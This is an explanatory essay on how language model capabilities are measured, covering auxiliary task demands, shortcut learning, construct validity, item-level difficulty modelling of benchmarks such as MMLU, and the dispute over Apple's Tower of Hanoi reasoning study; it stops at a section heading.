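An auxiliary demand is something a test requires besides the target capability. For example, putting sums into a story adds a demand for reading to an arithmetic test. Using larger numbers adds ordinary difficulty, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested each of four abilities with a more demanding and a less demanding method.

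| Ability | More demanding method | Less demanding method |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy: continue a pattern in a grid of digits | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of listed answers |
| Reflection: reject a tempting wrong answer | Write the answer | Compare the probabilities of the correct and tempting answers |
| Word prediction: supply the last word of a passage | Ask which word comes next, then measure the correct word's probability | Measure its probability directly after the passage |
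| Grammar: tell a correct sentence from an incorrect one | Ask which sentence is more correct | Compare the probabilities of the two sentences |

The less demanding methods work because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can read these probabilities without asking the model a question. In the grammar test, a model succeeds if it gives "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

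Hu and Frank tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned to follow instructions. The models generally did better under the less demanding methods. For three of the abilities, Hu and Frank measured the gap between methods as a difference in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a success rate p. On this scale, a rise from 80% to 90% counts as 0.81 and a rise from 50% to 60% as 0.41, because ten points are harder to gain near the top. For word prediction, they compared log probabilities directly.

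The gap was larger for smaller models. The relationship with size was statistically significant for analogy (p = 0.009), grammar (p = 0.046) and word prediction (p = 0.005), but not for reflection. The relationship also varied by model family, and for the Pythia models the gap changed little with size on three of the four tests. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points during training. On both analogy and word prediction, the ability appeared earlier with the less demanding method.

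Hu and Frank suggest that larger models have spare capacity for the extra work a test requires, such as interpreting a question about language or keeping a result available while processing other text. A small model may have enough capacity for the ability being tested but not for this extra work as well.

But guessing could explain part of the gap. In one reflection problem, a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3. A model that picked between these two answers at random would be right half the time but would rarely write "$1.50" by luck, so it would show a large gap without any hidden ability. Small models did give the correct answer slightly higher probability than the tempting one, but they gave much higher probability to odd answers that were neither.

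The analogy test has the same weakness, since it also compares writing an answer with choosing one. The grammar test avoids it because guessing would score 50% under either method, but its result was only just significant. Word prediction gives the clearest statistical result, but its less demanding method is the task the models were trained on.

### Preparation and nested grammar

People usually receive more help with a test than models do. In 2022 Lakretz and colleagues compared people with language models on nested sentences in which each verb had to agree with its own subject. In "The keys that the man beside the cars holds are rusty", "holds" agrees with "man" and "are" agrees with "keys". People did better than the models on the difficult sentences.

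Lampinen noticed that the human participants had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. As Millière and Rathkopf recount, Lampinen repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt. The models then did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than people had faced. The examples may have taught the models about the sentences as well as the task, but the training given to people could have done the same. The original result therefore could not show that people handled nesting better under equal conditions.

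### Later tests on stronger models

More recent studies support the general point about demands but not Hu and Frank's ranking of the methods. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) reports that, for larger models, asking the model to choose between sentences can work better than comparing the sentences' probabilities, by a wide margin for Gemma 4. Measuring probabilities has its own auxiliary demand, because a sentence's probability depends on its style as well as its grammar. A correct sentence in an unusual style may therefore look less grammatical than it is.

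*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found an advantage for prompting in nearly all the models it covered. It tested scalar inference, such as taking "some guests left" to mean that not all of them did. But the score was the share of "true" responses, so a general tendency to answer "true" could also have raised it.

*Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) tested models on nested and other difficult sentences and found that reasoning before answering helped the larger DeepSeek and Qwen models but hurt the weakest ones. Writing out useful reasoning may be too hard for a small model.

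The amount of reasoning can also greatly affect a strong model's score. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models shuffled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether the person at one end of the line was in front of the person at the other. The lines had 4 to 1,024 people. GPT-5.4 answered 77.1% of the questions correctly with no reasoning, 97.7% with a low reasoning setting and 99.9% with a high one. The score without reasoning would have understated what the model could do with more computation.

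### What counts as trying

Sometimes a model fails a task because it does something else instead. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin allow for this by holding that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, such as a suitable prompt, it reliably succeeds when it "tries". In their sense, a model tries to add two numbers if adding them is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it has any intention. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites Harding and Sharadin's work for the distinction between competence and performance.

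A proposed behavioural test for whether a model is trying to do a task checks that its output changes when researchers alter something relevant to the task and stays the same when they alter something irrelevant. If a prompt tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34, the model's answer of 57 is correct. But it would give the same answer if the first number were 24, so it was not adding. A model that answers wrongly can still be trying if its answer depends on the numbers and not on the wording.

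To evaluate a capability, researchers would ask many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that fail the test for whether the model was trying, and calculate the success rate for the rest. They would normally discard a refusal, because a model that declines to add two numbers would probably decline to add two others.

Abbreviated answers are harder to classify. If a researcher asks for the numbers from 1 to 1,000 in words, a model may write the first twenty followed by "and so on". This counts as an attempt if the researcher wants to test whether the model can describe the sequence, but not if the test is whether it can write the sequence in full. The same distinction matters when models decline to write out long puzzle solutions.

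Discarding outputs in which a model declines a problem can make it look too capable. Suppose a model attempts 20 of 100 long problems and solves 18. Its success rate is 90% among attempts but only 18% overall. If it attempts only the problems it can solve, the 90% rate is weak evidence of its ability on the other 80. Harding and Sharadin therefore warn against drawing conclusions from a narrow range of attempts. Researchers could report both rates and then look for a prompt that produces more attempts. If the success rate among attempts stayed near 90%, that would suggest the model could have solved many of the problems it had declined.

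Harding and Sharadin also consider a model trained so thoroughly against hate speech that no prompt could make it try to produce any. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet the training seems to have removed the ability. One possible fix is to consider only actions that the model has some real probability of taking.

### Success by shortcut

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied the opposite error in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A program could recognise this by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words. The second method fails on "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but does not imply that the actor paid the judge.

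McCoy and colleagues tested models that had learned the task from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. They counted 2,158 training examples that supported the word-overlap shortcut and 261 that contradicted it, so a model that used the shortcut would usually be right.

HANS contains 30,000 sentence pairs built from templates. It covers the word-overlap shortcut and two narrower versions of it. A model using the first of these takes a sentence to imply any unbroken run of its words, so it would wrongly infer "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". A model using the second takes a sentence to imply any complete clause inside it, so it would wrongly infer "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Each shortcut gives the right answer on half of the items that test it.

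All four models had scored well on MNLI, with BERT the highest at about 84%. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it gave the wrong one, most of their scores were below 10%, although random guessing would have scored 50%. A model that always used the shortcut would score 50% overall and appear to be guessing.

McCoy and colleagues checked whether HANS was too hard. They used only verbs that appeared in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the MNLI training data. Online workers scored 76% and trained linguists 97%. The workers did about equally well on items where the first sentence implied the second (75%) and items where it did not (77%), so the shortcuts probably did not cause their errors.

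The programs may still have had the grammatical information they needed. BERT had done well on other tests that required it to identify a verb's subject, yet it scored 0% on HANS items that swapped subject and object. McCoy and colleagues thought the MNLI examples had not made clear how to use this information. They retrained the programs with 30,000 extra examples in the style of HANS, about 8% of the size of the original training set, and most then did very well. But the programs did not always apply what they had learned to new kinds of examples. BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that implied the second sentence when its extra training had included only passives that did not.

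These programs are obsolete, but current tests can also allow shortcuts. In Jiang and Zhai's task, the person at each end of the line appears in only one statement. That statement is enough to answer the question, so GPT-5.4 could have earned its near-perfect scores without working through a chain of 1,024 people.

### Can any failure count against a capability?

If researchers can blame every failure on an auxiliary demand, no result could count against a capability. Defining competence by ideal conditions adds to the problem, because a defender can always say the conditions were not ideal. Harding and Sharadin's account faces a similar objection, since no one can test every possible prompt.

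The usual reply is that an excuse has to make its own prediction, which can turn out to be false. The vocal-tract explanation predicted that a chimpanzee could learn a sign language, but the chimpanzee Nim did not learn the syntax of one. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) suggests that models miscount the letters in "strawberry" because they receive the word in chunks such as "str", "aw" and "berry" and have no direct access to its letters. If so, the same models should do better when spaces separate the letters.

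Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat average human scores on puzzles that required them to continue a pattern of letters. When Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models' scores fell, which they took as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models did badly without a tool such as a computer program. If this explanation is right, scores should recover when a model can use such a tool. It would be wrong if a model could count the positions correctly and still failed the analogies.

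Millière and Rathkopf add that a demand can excuse a failure only if it actually lowers performance and is conceptually separate from the ability under test. Researchers can check whether a demand lowers performance by adding it to a task that a model already does well. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) uses this design, combining sentence comprehension with arithmetic and keeping only the sentence types that a model understood at least 80% of the time without the arithmetic.

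Jiang and Zhai avoid much of the problem with a stricter standard that requires a model to be right at every size and in every equivalent wording. Any failure counts against competence, whatever its cause. In a separate test with 2,048 people in the line, GPT-5.4 on its high reasoning setting scored 94.0% with the original wording. It scored 65.0% when some statements took the reverse form, such as "Bob is behind Amy", and none of its answers had been cut off.

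These figures imply that GPT-5.4 was right on both wordings for about 63% of the pairs and wrong on both for about 4%. For the remaining third, its answer changed with the wording. Applied strictly, Harding and Sharadin's test would discard those pairs as cases where the model was not trying, leaving a success rate of about 94% on the rest. Jiang and Zhai count them as failures, which gives a rate of about 63%.

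## The case for validating a difficulty axis as psychologists validate a test

Specialists in psychological testing would want a benchmark's designer to decide in advance how to count such inconsistent answers, by stating what the score should measure and which results would be evidence that it doesn't. They would treat a difficulty axis as a hypothesis to test. For example, the claim that adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi tests planning could be false even if scores fall smoothly as disks are added.

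Psychologists often fail to meet this standard themselves. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow the programme Cronbach and Meehl set out in 1955, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Three theories of validity

Cronbach and Meehl held that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. They called this system of laws a nomological network. A small network for planning might predict that scores fall as puzzles require more looking ahead, rise along with scores on other planning tasks, and are nearly unrelated to spelling scores. The designer then checks each prediction.

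The first checks can be rough. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of temperature, which people originally judged by touch. People came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because it agreed with touch, and then because it gave more regular results, such as nearly the same melting point for every sample of a material. Eventually they trusted it over touch. Researchers might likewise build a benchmark from their impressions of which puzzles need more planning, and later use its results to correct those impressions.

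Messick, and later the measurement theorist Michael Kane, asked instead for an argument that supports each interpretation and use of a score. Suppose a firm takes a falling Tower of Hanoi curve as a reason not to let a model schedule deliveries. The firm has to argue that results on the tested puzzles hold for all puzzles of that kind, that performance on those puzzles reflects planning in general, and that general planning ability predicts performance on schedules with real vans and deadlines. If any of these inferences is weak, the decision is poorly supported, even if the scores are accurate. A researcher who only wants to know which of two models solves more of these puzzles needs just the first inference.

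Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter standard, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. By this standard, a success curve is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding disks changes the puzzle and not the model's planning ability. To show the causal link, a researcher would have to change the model's planning ability, or find models that differ in it, and show that the scores change as a result.

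Freiesleben argues that the network theory suits language models best. His objection to the causal theory is that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving in certain ways. Researchers who study the computations inside models have found mechanisms for narrow behaviours such as addition, but not for reasoning as a whole. His objection to Messick and Kane is that a theory about justifying uses of test scores does little to explain what reasoning is. Kane himself accepted that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a network to support them. Networks are also easier to build for models than for people, because researchers can run the same models through many more tests than human volunteers would tolerate.

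Borsboom and his co-authors had already answered part of this case. They argued that correlations can't establish validity, however large they are, and that few, if any, psychological terms can be defined by their relations to other terms. *The end of construct validity* (Borsboom, Cramer and colleagues, 2009) added an example from chemistry. Early chemists believed that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston. If validity were the strength of the evidence for an interpretation, a supposed measure of phlogiston would have been valid until chemists refuted the theory, even though phlogiston never existed.

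Freiesleben replies that a real cause should produce correlations, so a match with the network is at least a necessary condition. Even if there is no such cause, he thinks a match partly justifies describing models in the vocabulary of human psychology. A causal theorist will probably find that too generous. Cronbach and Meehl also noted an exception to the claim of necessity. Two tests of the same construct can correlate weakly if some other attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. For example, a habit of writing long explanations might help a model on one planning test and make it run out of tokens on another.

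Supporters of Messick and Kane reply instead that researchers can combine the theories. The network defines planning, causal evidence supports that definition where researchers can get any, and the argument connects the result to a decision. Freiesleben mentions this proposal and expects arguments about use to matter more once researchers have better theories of what models can do.

Under all three theories, a failed prediction doesn't show what is at fault. Freiesleben's example comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading account of human abilities, which links reasoning with working memory. Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory. The benchmarks may be faulty, or a theory of human abilities may not fit models. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, since the field has only begun to validate them.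 *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology* (2022) separates the two possibilities by distinguishing the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct. For example, if "planning" is not one ability in a language model, a better puzzle won't make it possible to measure it as one.

### Adding up the demands of an item

A designer can test the claim about disks by breaking each item's difficulty into parts. The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer described in 1973 and which Loe and colleagues used for their number series, keeps the logistic formula for the chance of success. But it calculates each item's difficulty, b, from the demands of the item:

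b = Σ w_k q_k

q_k is the amount of demand k in the item, which the designer records before testing anyone. The weight w_k is the difficulty that one unit of that demand adds, and Σ means the products are summed. Researchers estimate the weights from the test-takers' answers.

Suppose a designer shows many models a position partway through the Tower of Hanoi and asks for the next few moves. The designer records two demands, the number of disks and the number of moves to write. The difficulties in this table are invented.

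| Item | Disks | Moves to write | Difficulty (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 1.2 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 2.2 |
| C | 8 | 55 | 4.2 |

Items A and B differ by four disks and 1.0 in difficulty, so each disk adds 0.25. Items B and C differ by 50 moves and 2.0 in difficulty, so each move adds 0.04. The formula is therefore b = 0.25 × disks + 0.04 × moves, which gives the right value for item A (1.0 + 0.2).

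The formula also predicts that an item with six disks and 30 moves will have a difficulty of 1.5 + 1.2, or 2.7. If the difficulty estimated from the models' answers is near 2.7, the formula has passed a test it could have failed. If the estimate is 4, the designer has missed something that makes such items hard.

With these weights, a full eight-disk solution of 255 moves would have a difficulty of 2.0 + 10.2 = 12.2, with more than 80% coming from writing the moves. This assumes that each move adds the same difficulty far beyond the 55 moves tested. If so, the puzzle would mostly test whether a model can write long answers. This would be hard to detect with an ordinary Tower of Hanoi benchmark, because the number of disks fixes the number of moves.

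The method can only estimate weights for demands that someone has recorded. If training has made small puzzles more familiar to models and the designer doesn't record familiarity, its effect will inflate the weight for disks. A good fit also doesn't establish what a feature measures. It could show that more disks make puzzles harder without showing that the added difficulty comes from planning.

### What makes MMLU questions hard

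Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, applied this approach to MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding). The benchmark has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and researchers often treat its single score as a measure of general capability. Paquin and Jain estimated the difficulty of every question from the answers of 1,000 models with public weights. The estimates were very stable, with a correlation of 0.992 between those from two random halves of the models.

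A program then measured nine features of each question's wording. One was reasoning depth, the longest chain of operations the program could find in the text. Others included sentence complexity, word rarity, and entity density (the share of words that name particular people, places and the like). Paquin and Jain added an error term to the formula because no set of features accounts for all of an item's difficulty.

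The nine features together explained 3.57% of the variation in difficulty. Paquin and Jain note that similar methods explain 10% to 30% on tests with a single kind of item, whereas MMLU mixes 57 subjects. A small language model that read each question and its answer options explained 12.7%, which they treat as the ceiling for any prediction from text. That can't be a true ceiling, because knowing only a question's subject explained 13.5%, and combining the two explained 16.0%. These measures of wording left most of the variation in the difficulty of MMLU questions unexplained.

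The paper's abstract nevertheless states that MMLU mainly tests factual retrieval rather than reasoning. To support this, Paquin and Jain used the benchmark designers' division of subjects into STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and the rest, which account for about 78% of the questions. They hypothesized that STEM questions need more reasoning and the others more recall, though they admit that College Biology takes plenty of recall and that Formal Logic, which is outside the STEM group, takes reasoning.

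They estimated a correlation of 0.965 between models' STEM and non-STEM abilities. They stress that this is below 1, and a statistical model with two abilities predicted hidden answers better than one with a single ability. But on average across roughly 700,000 hidden answers, the two-ability model raised the probability given to the actual result by only about 0.03% of its value. A correlation of 0.965 also means the two abilities share about 93% of their variation. If STEM scores reflect reasoning and the other scores reflect retrieval, these models hardly differ in their balance of the two.

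Paquin and Jain also compared how each of the nine features related to difficulty inside and outside STEM. Only the contrast for entity density remained significant after every correction, including those for making nine comparisons and for the grouping of questions by subject (p = 0.014). A joint test of all nine contrasts fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.060). STEM questions with more names were harder, while names made practically no difference in other subjects. Paquin and Jain suggest that names add constraints to a STEM problem but serve as memory cues elsewhere. However, if names were useful cues, non-STEM questions with more of them should have been easier, and the results don't show this.

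Other figures in the audit fit the retrieval claim poorly. Paquin and Jain chose entity density and word rarity to capture the demand for retrieval, but outside STEM neither was closely related to difficulty. Reasoning depth was the feature most strongly related to it there. This doesn't show that MMLU tests reasoning, because the depth measure is doubtful. When Paquin and Jain controlled for length, the measure did not track the difficulty that people had assigned to the competition problems in MATH.

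The audit warns that 22% of the top 50 models overall would drop out of the top 50 if ranked on STEM alone. But when Paquin and Jain ranked the models on random groups of 19 subjects, the same number as in STEM, 22.4% dropped out. A random group of that size therefore changes the top 50 about as much as STEM does.

An earlier experiment that Paquin and Jain cite is better evidence for the claim. Wang and colleagues, who built MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, found that asking models to reason step by step did not raise their MMLU scores, and sometimes lowered them, but helped a great deal on MMLU-Pro. The experiment changed how the models worked on the questions, so it is more direct evidence about retrieval than the wording is. It dates from 2024, so it may not describe current models.

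On any multiple-choice difficulty axis, a flat success curve can mean that a model was guessing throughout. With four options, a weak model that already scores near 25% has little room to fall, which can make abler models appear to lose much more accuracy as reasoning depth increases. In the audit, the correlation between a model's ability and its slope on STEM questions was −0.772. Paquin and Jain then simulated models that guessed in this way and did not differ in their response to depth, and the same calculation gave an even stronger correlation, −0.899. After they built guessing into the formula, abler models were still slightly more sensitive to depth. An increase of one standard deviation in depth lowered the log odds of success without guessing by 0.30 for an average model and by about 0.39 for a model one unit higher in ability.

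### Whether scores rise and fall together

Few benchmark designers collect the evidence that a network requires. In their review, Bean and colleagues found that 35.2% of the articles compared results with other benchmarks for similar phenomena, 32.4% with a human baseline and 31.2% with a more realistic setting. Roughly half gave some evidence of construct validity, but that half includes articles whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

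Many articles also had problems at earlier stages. Most (78.2%) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. In 61.2% of the benchmarks, the phenomenon was a composite of several abilities, which Bean and colleagues recommend measuring separately. In 27.0%, at least some items were chosen because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of an exam that students sit without calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so scores on it can't predict how well a model handles large numbers. The percentages are approximate, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

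When researchers compare scores across benchmarks, they look for two patterns. Convergent validity requires that tests of the same construct correlate with each other, and discriminant validity requires that they correlate less with tests of other constructs. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that if a mathematics benchmark correlates as well with a history quiz as with another mathematics benchmark, its scores are not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

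Language models often fail the second requirement. Kearns studied 19 varied tasks from BIG-Bench Hard and found an average correlation of 0.64 between them. Some of this came from size, because bigger models tend to do better at almost everything. Once Kearns removed the part of each score predictable from parameter count, the average fell to 0.48. Size can affect a difficulty axis in the same way. If large models solve bigger Tower of Hanoi puzzles and also do better on other planning tests, the correlation may have nothing to do with planning. Comparing models of similar size would be fairer.

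Kearns also used factor analysis to look for a few underlying quantities that could explain the correlations between many scores. In a standard version, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the shared variation and tracked model size. Kearns then built a version in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores along a logistic curve. Its three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. But a version with the logistic curve and no information about size split the variation almost identically, so the change of scale from the logistic curve, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The number of capabilities a researcher finds can therefore depend on how they scale the scores.

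Kearns' version also had a lower average error than an existing method when predicting tasks left out of the analysis (1.16 against 1.47). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it came from a single task.

*BenchMIRT*, which the American research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, analyses each question in a benchmark separately. It uses multidimensional item response theory, which gives each model several abilities and each question a slope for every ability. With two abilities, the chance of success depends on a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the abilities, a₁ and a₂ are the slopes, and d sets the question's overall difficulty. A question with a large a₁ and a small a₂ mostly reflects the first ability.

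Ai2 applied the method to 100 models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without specifying what each benchmark was supposed to measure. It found two main dimensions, which it identified as safety and general reasoning. This is unsurprising, since ten of the benchmarks came from a safety suite and six were reasoning tests. The positions of individual benchmarks on these dimensions are more informative. BBQ, a test of social bias, aligned much more with reasoning than with safety. One of its questions describes a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber, and a model can get it wrong by confusing who did what. A low BBQ score may therefore partly reflect poor reasoning rather than prejudice.

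Scores on WMDP, which covers dangerous knowledge, also correlated with reasoning ability, but models that reasoned better scored worse. The benchmark gives a better score to a model that fails to supply the knowledge, so a model could score well through ignorance.

The statistics do not show what each dimension measures. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a test of whether models comply with harmful requests, and found that one dimension was too few to explain the answers, but its exploratory analysis could not show which constructs the other dimensions represented. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, also warn that AI benchmarks often depart from the conditions of human testing. There are fewer models than students, and the models are often closely related. The 1,000 models in the MMLU audit, for example,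 came from only 50 combinations of model family and size.

### A disagreement over economic benchmarks

Researchers can also ask whether a benchmark adds anything to existing ones. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) asked this about four "economic" benchmarks, which are meant to represent paid professional work and tasks with many steps. The data came from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and covered 96 model configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, with scores on all four economic benchmarks and eight others.

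Zhu's structural test checked whether the economic benchmarks formed a factor of their own. Zhu decided in advance to keep a factor only if it was stronger than random data of the same size would produce. Only one factor passed, both before and after Zhu removed the effect of release date, so the economic benchmarks did not form a separate factor.

The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of those eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, a larger improvement than chance would produce. Zhu concludes that the two tests give conflicting results, and that anyone who claims a benchmark is valid should say which test it passed.

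Using three factors also improved predictions for the eight non-economic benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the gain isn't evidence of a separate economic capability. It suggests only that one number leaves out something useful about models in general. But the advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted the data less well. Each time Zhu hid one of the four economic benchmarks, the other three remained among the predictors. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a stronger test.

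A designer could run the structural test on the levels of a difficulty axis. If extra disks only increase the demand for planning, one ability should account for the scores at every size. A separate factor for the large puzzles would suggest that those scores depend mainly on another demand, such as answer length. Scores bunched near 0% or 100% can also produce a spurious factor, so the designer would have to rule that out first.

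### Prediction without a construct

One objection to all this work is that a prediction can be useful without a construct. Cronbach and Meehl accepted part of the point. An employer who tests job applicants with blocks cares only whether the scores predict good work. Zhu's simple average predicts most of the variation in economic scores, although nobody has shown what it measures. A buyer who wants to know how a model will do on a familiar kind of task may reasonably prefer such an average to a score with a carefully developed theory behind it that predicts less well.

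Cronbach and Meehl replied that people usually need predictions for new situations, where no one has measured the correlation. An unexplained correlation can also break down without warning. Zhu found that about half of the variation in the dominant factor followed models' release dates. If puzzle scores predict scheduling skill only because newer models do better at both, the scores won't help a buyer choose between two models released in the same month. The objection therefore holds for repeated use in familiar conditions, but it doesn't support a researcher's claim that a model can't plan, because that claim is about a construct.

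### Changing the model instead of the puzzle

Stronger evidence comes from changing the test-taker, as the causal theory requires. Cronbach and Meehl described an early example in which Porteus found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain surgery but no worse on ordinary verbal tests. Porteus argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of "planfulness". Cronbach and Meehl also noted that if coaching raises both a pupil's test score and schoolwork, the test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning, but if coaching raises only the score, the test is a poor measure.

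A researcher could train a model on large Tower of Hanoi puzzles and test it on unrelated planning problems with short answers. Improvement on both would support the idea that solving the puzzles uses planning. If the puzzle scores alone rose, the training might have taught the model only to write long lists of moves.

Researchers can also study how a model reaches its answers. Cronbach and Meehl recommended watching people take a test, because a mathematics score means something different if most errors come from misreading the questions. With a language model, researchers can go further and alter its internal computations. They might look for an internal record of where the disks are, change one disk's position in that record, and see whether the next move changes to match. If it does, the model was using the record rather than reproducing a memorised solution.

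Each kind of evidence in the table can exclude a different explanation for a low or falling score, or for a high one.

| Evidence | Rival explanation it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Item modelling: recorded demands predict difficulty | Another recorded demand, such as answer length, made the items hard | Demands that nobody recorded, and whether the feature really stands for planning |
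| Convergence and divergence: scores correlate with other planning tests and less with unrelated tests | The scores reflect a peculiarity of one puzzle, or general skill at benchmarks | Whether the planning tests share another demand, such as long answers |
| Prediction of new tasks: scores forecast results on tasks left out of the analysis | The pattern fits only the benchmarks in which researchers found it | Why the forecast works, and whether it will hold for other kinds of model |
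| Transfer after training: practice on the puzzle improves other planning | The puzzle rewards only skills specific to itself | Whether the model lacked the ability before training or merely failed to use it |
| Internal mechanism: altering a computation changes the answer as predicted | The model recites a stored answer or uses an unrelated shortcut | Whether the same mechanism operates in larger puzzles and in other planning tasks |

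## The Tower of Hanoi dispute: does failure on large puzzles show inability?

Several of these rival explanations came up in a public dispute that began in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, reported that leading models failed completely on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles beyond a certain size. It suggested that current models may face "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Critics answered that some of the puzzles had no solution, that the answers were too long to write out, or that the models had stopped before attempting a full solution. Apple's researchers replied in a revised version, and other groups reran the puzzles with different prompts and newer models.

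### Apple's experiment

Shojaee and colleagues used four puzzles and controlled the difficulty of each through its size, N.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks to another rod | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (N + 1)^2 − 1 |
| River crossing | Take N actors and their N agents across a river in a small boat | Grows roughly in line with N; 11 for three pairs |
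| Blocks world | Rearrange two stacks of blocks, N in total, into one stack in a set order | Grows roughly in line with N |

In the river-crossing puzzle, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The rule applies on both banks and in the boat. The boat held two people in puzzles with two or three actor-agent pairs and three people in larger puzzles.

Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A program rejected any answer with an illegal move or the wrong final position, but the solution didn't have to be the shortest.

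Most of the comparisons paired a model that reasons at length before it answers (a "thinking" model) with a similar model that does not. The pairs were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Shojaee and colleagues added QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B for the version published at the NeurIPS conference.

On small puzzles, the non-thinking models matched or beat the thinking models and used fewer tokens. The thinking models did better on medium-sized puzzles. On large puzzles, both kinds scored zero or close to it. The pattern was the same when the researchers gave both kinds the same total number of tokens, which allowed the non-thinking models more attempts. On the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models' scores began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

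Shojaee and colleagues also counted the tokens the thinking models used for reasoning. The count rose with puzzle size at first but began to fall near the size where accuracy collapsed, even though the models were mostly well below the token limit. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini. Shojaee and colleagues interpreted the drop as a basic limit on how far the models' reasoning could scale with problem difficulty.

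In a further test, the researchers added a procedure for solving the puzzle to the prompt. They expected this to help, since following a procedure should take much less work than discovering one. But accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi and checker jumping collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes as before.

### River crossings with no solution

The simplest objection was that some of the puzzles were impossible. A boat with four or more seats can take any number of pairs across. A boat with two or three seats can take at most 2k − 1 pairs, where k is the number of seats, so three seats are enough for five pairs but not for six. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that Apple had tested six or more pairs with a three-seat boat and scored every answer as a failure. A model that correctly replied that the puzzle had no solution would have scored zero. (Lawsen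 credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing of this comment.)

Apple's researchers dropped these cases from the revised paper, explaining that six or more pairs need a four-seat boat, which changes the puzzle's structure. They argued that their main finding still held because most of the models' scores had already collapsed at three pairs. The three-pair puzzle takes only 11 crossings, and the first mistake typically came around the fourth crossing.

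Lawsen's objection therefore invalidates the results for six or more pairs but not the failure at three. That failure is some of Apple's best evidence, because an 11-crossing answer is far too short for length to be the problem. Shojaee and colleagues themselves suggest another explanation, that the models' training data probably contained few examples of this puzzle.

Not all models of that period seem to fail at three pairs, either. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only river crossings that have a solution. The model easily solved the puzzles with a two-seat boat, which have solutions only for up to three pairs.

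Lawsen raised a smaller problem with blocks world, where the original prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves but the scoring program accepted any valid sequence. Finding a nearly shortest solution is quick with the right method, but finding the shortest one is a much harder problem in general. A model that followed the instructions might have tried to minimize the number of moves even though this didn't affect the score. The revised paper's prompt asks only for a sequence of moves.

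### Whether the answer fits

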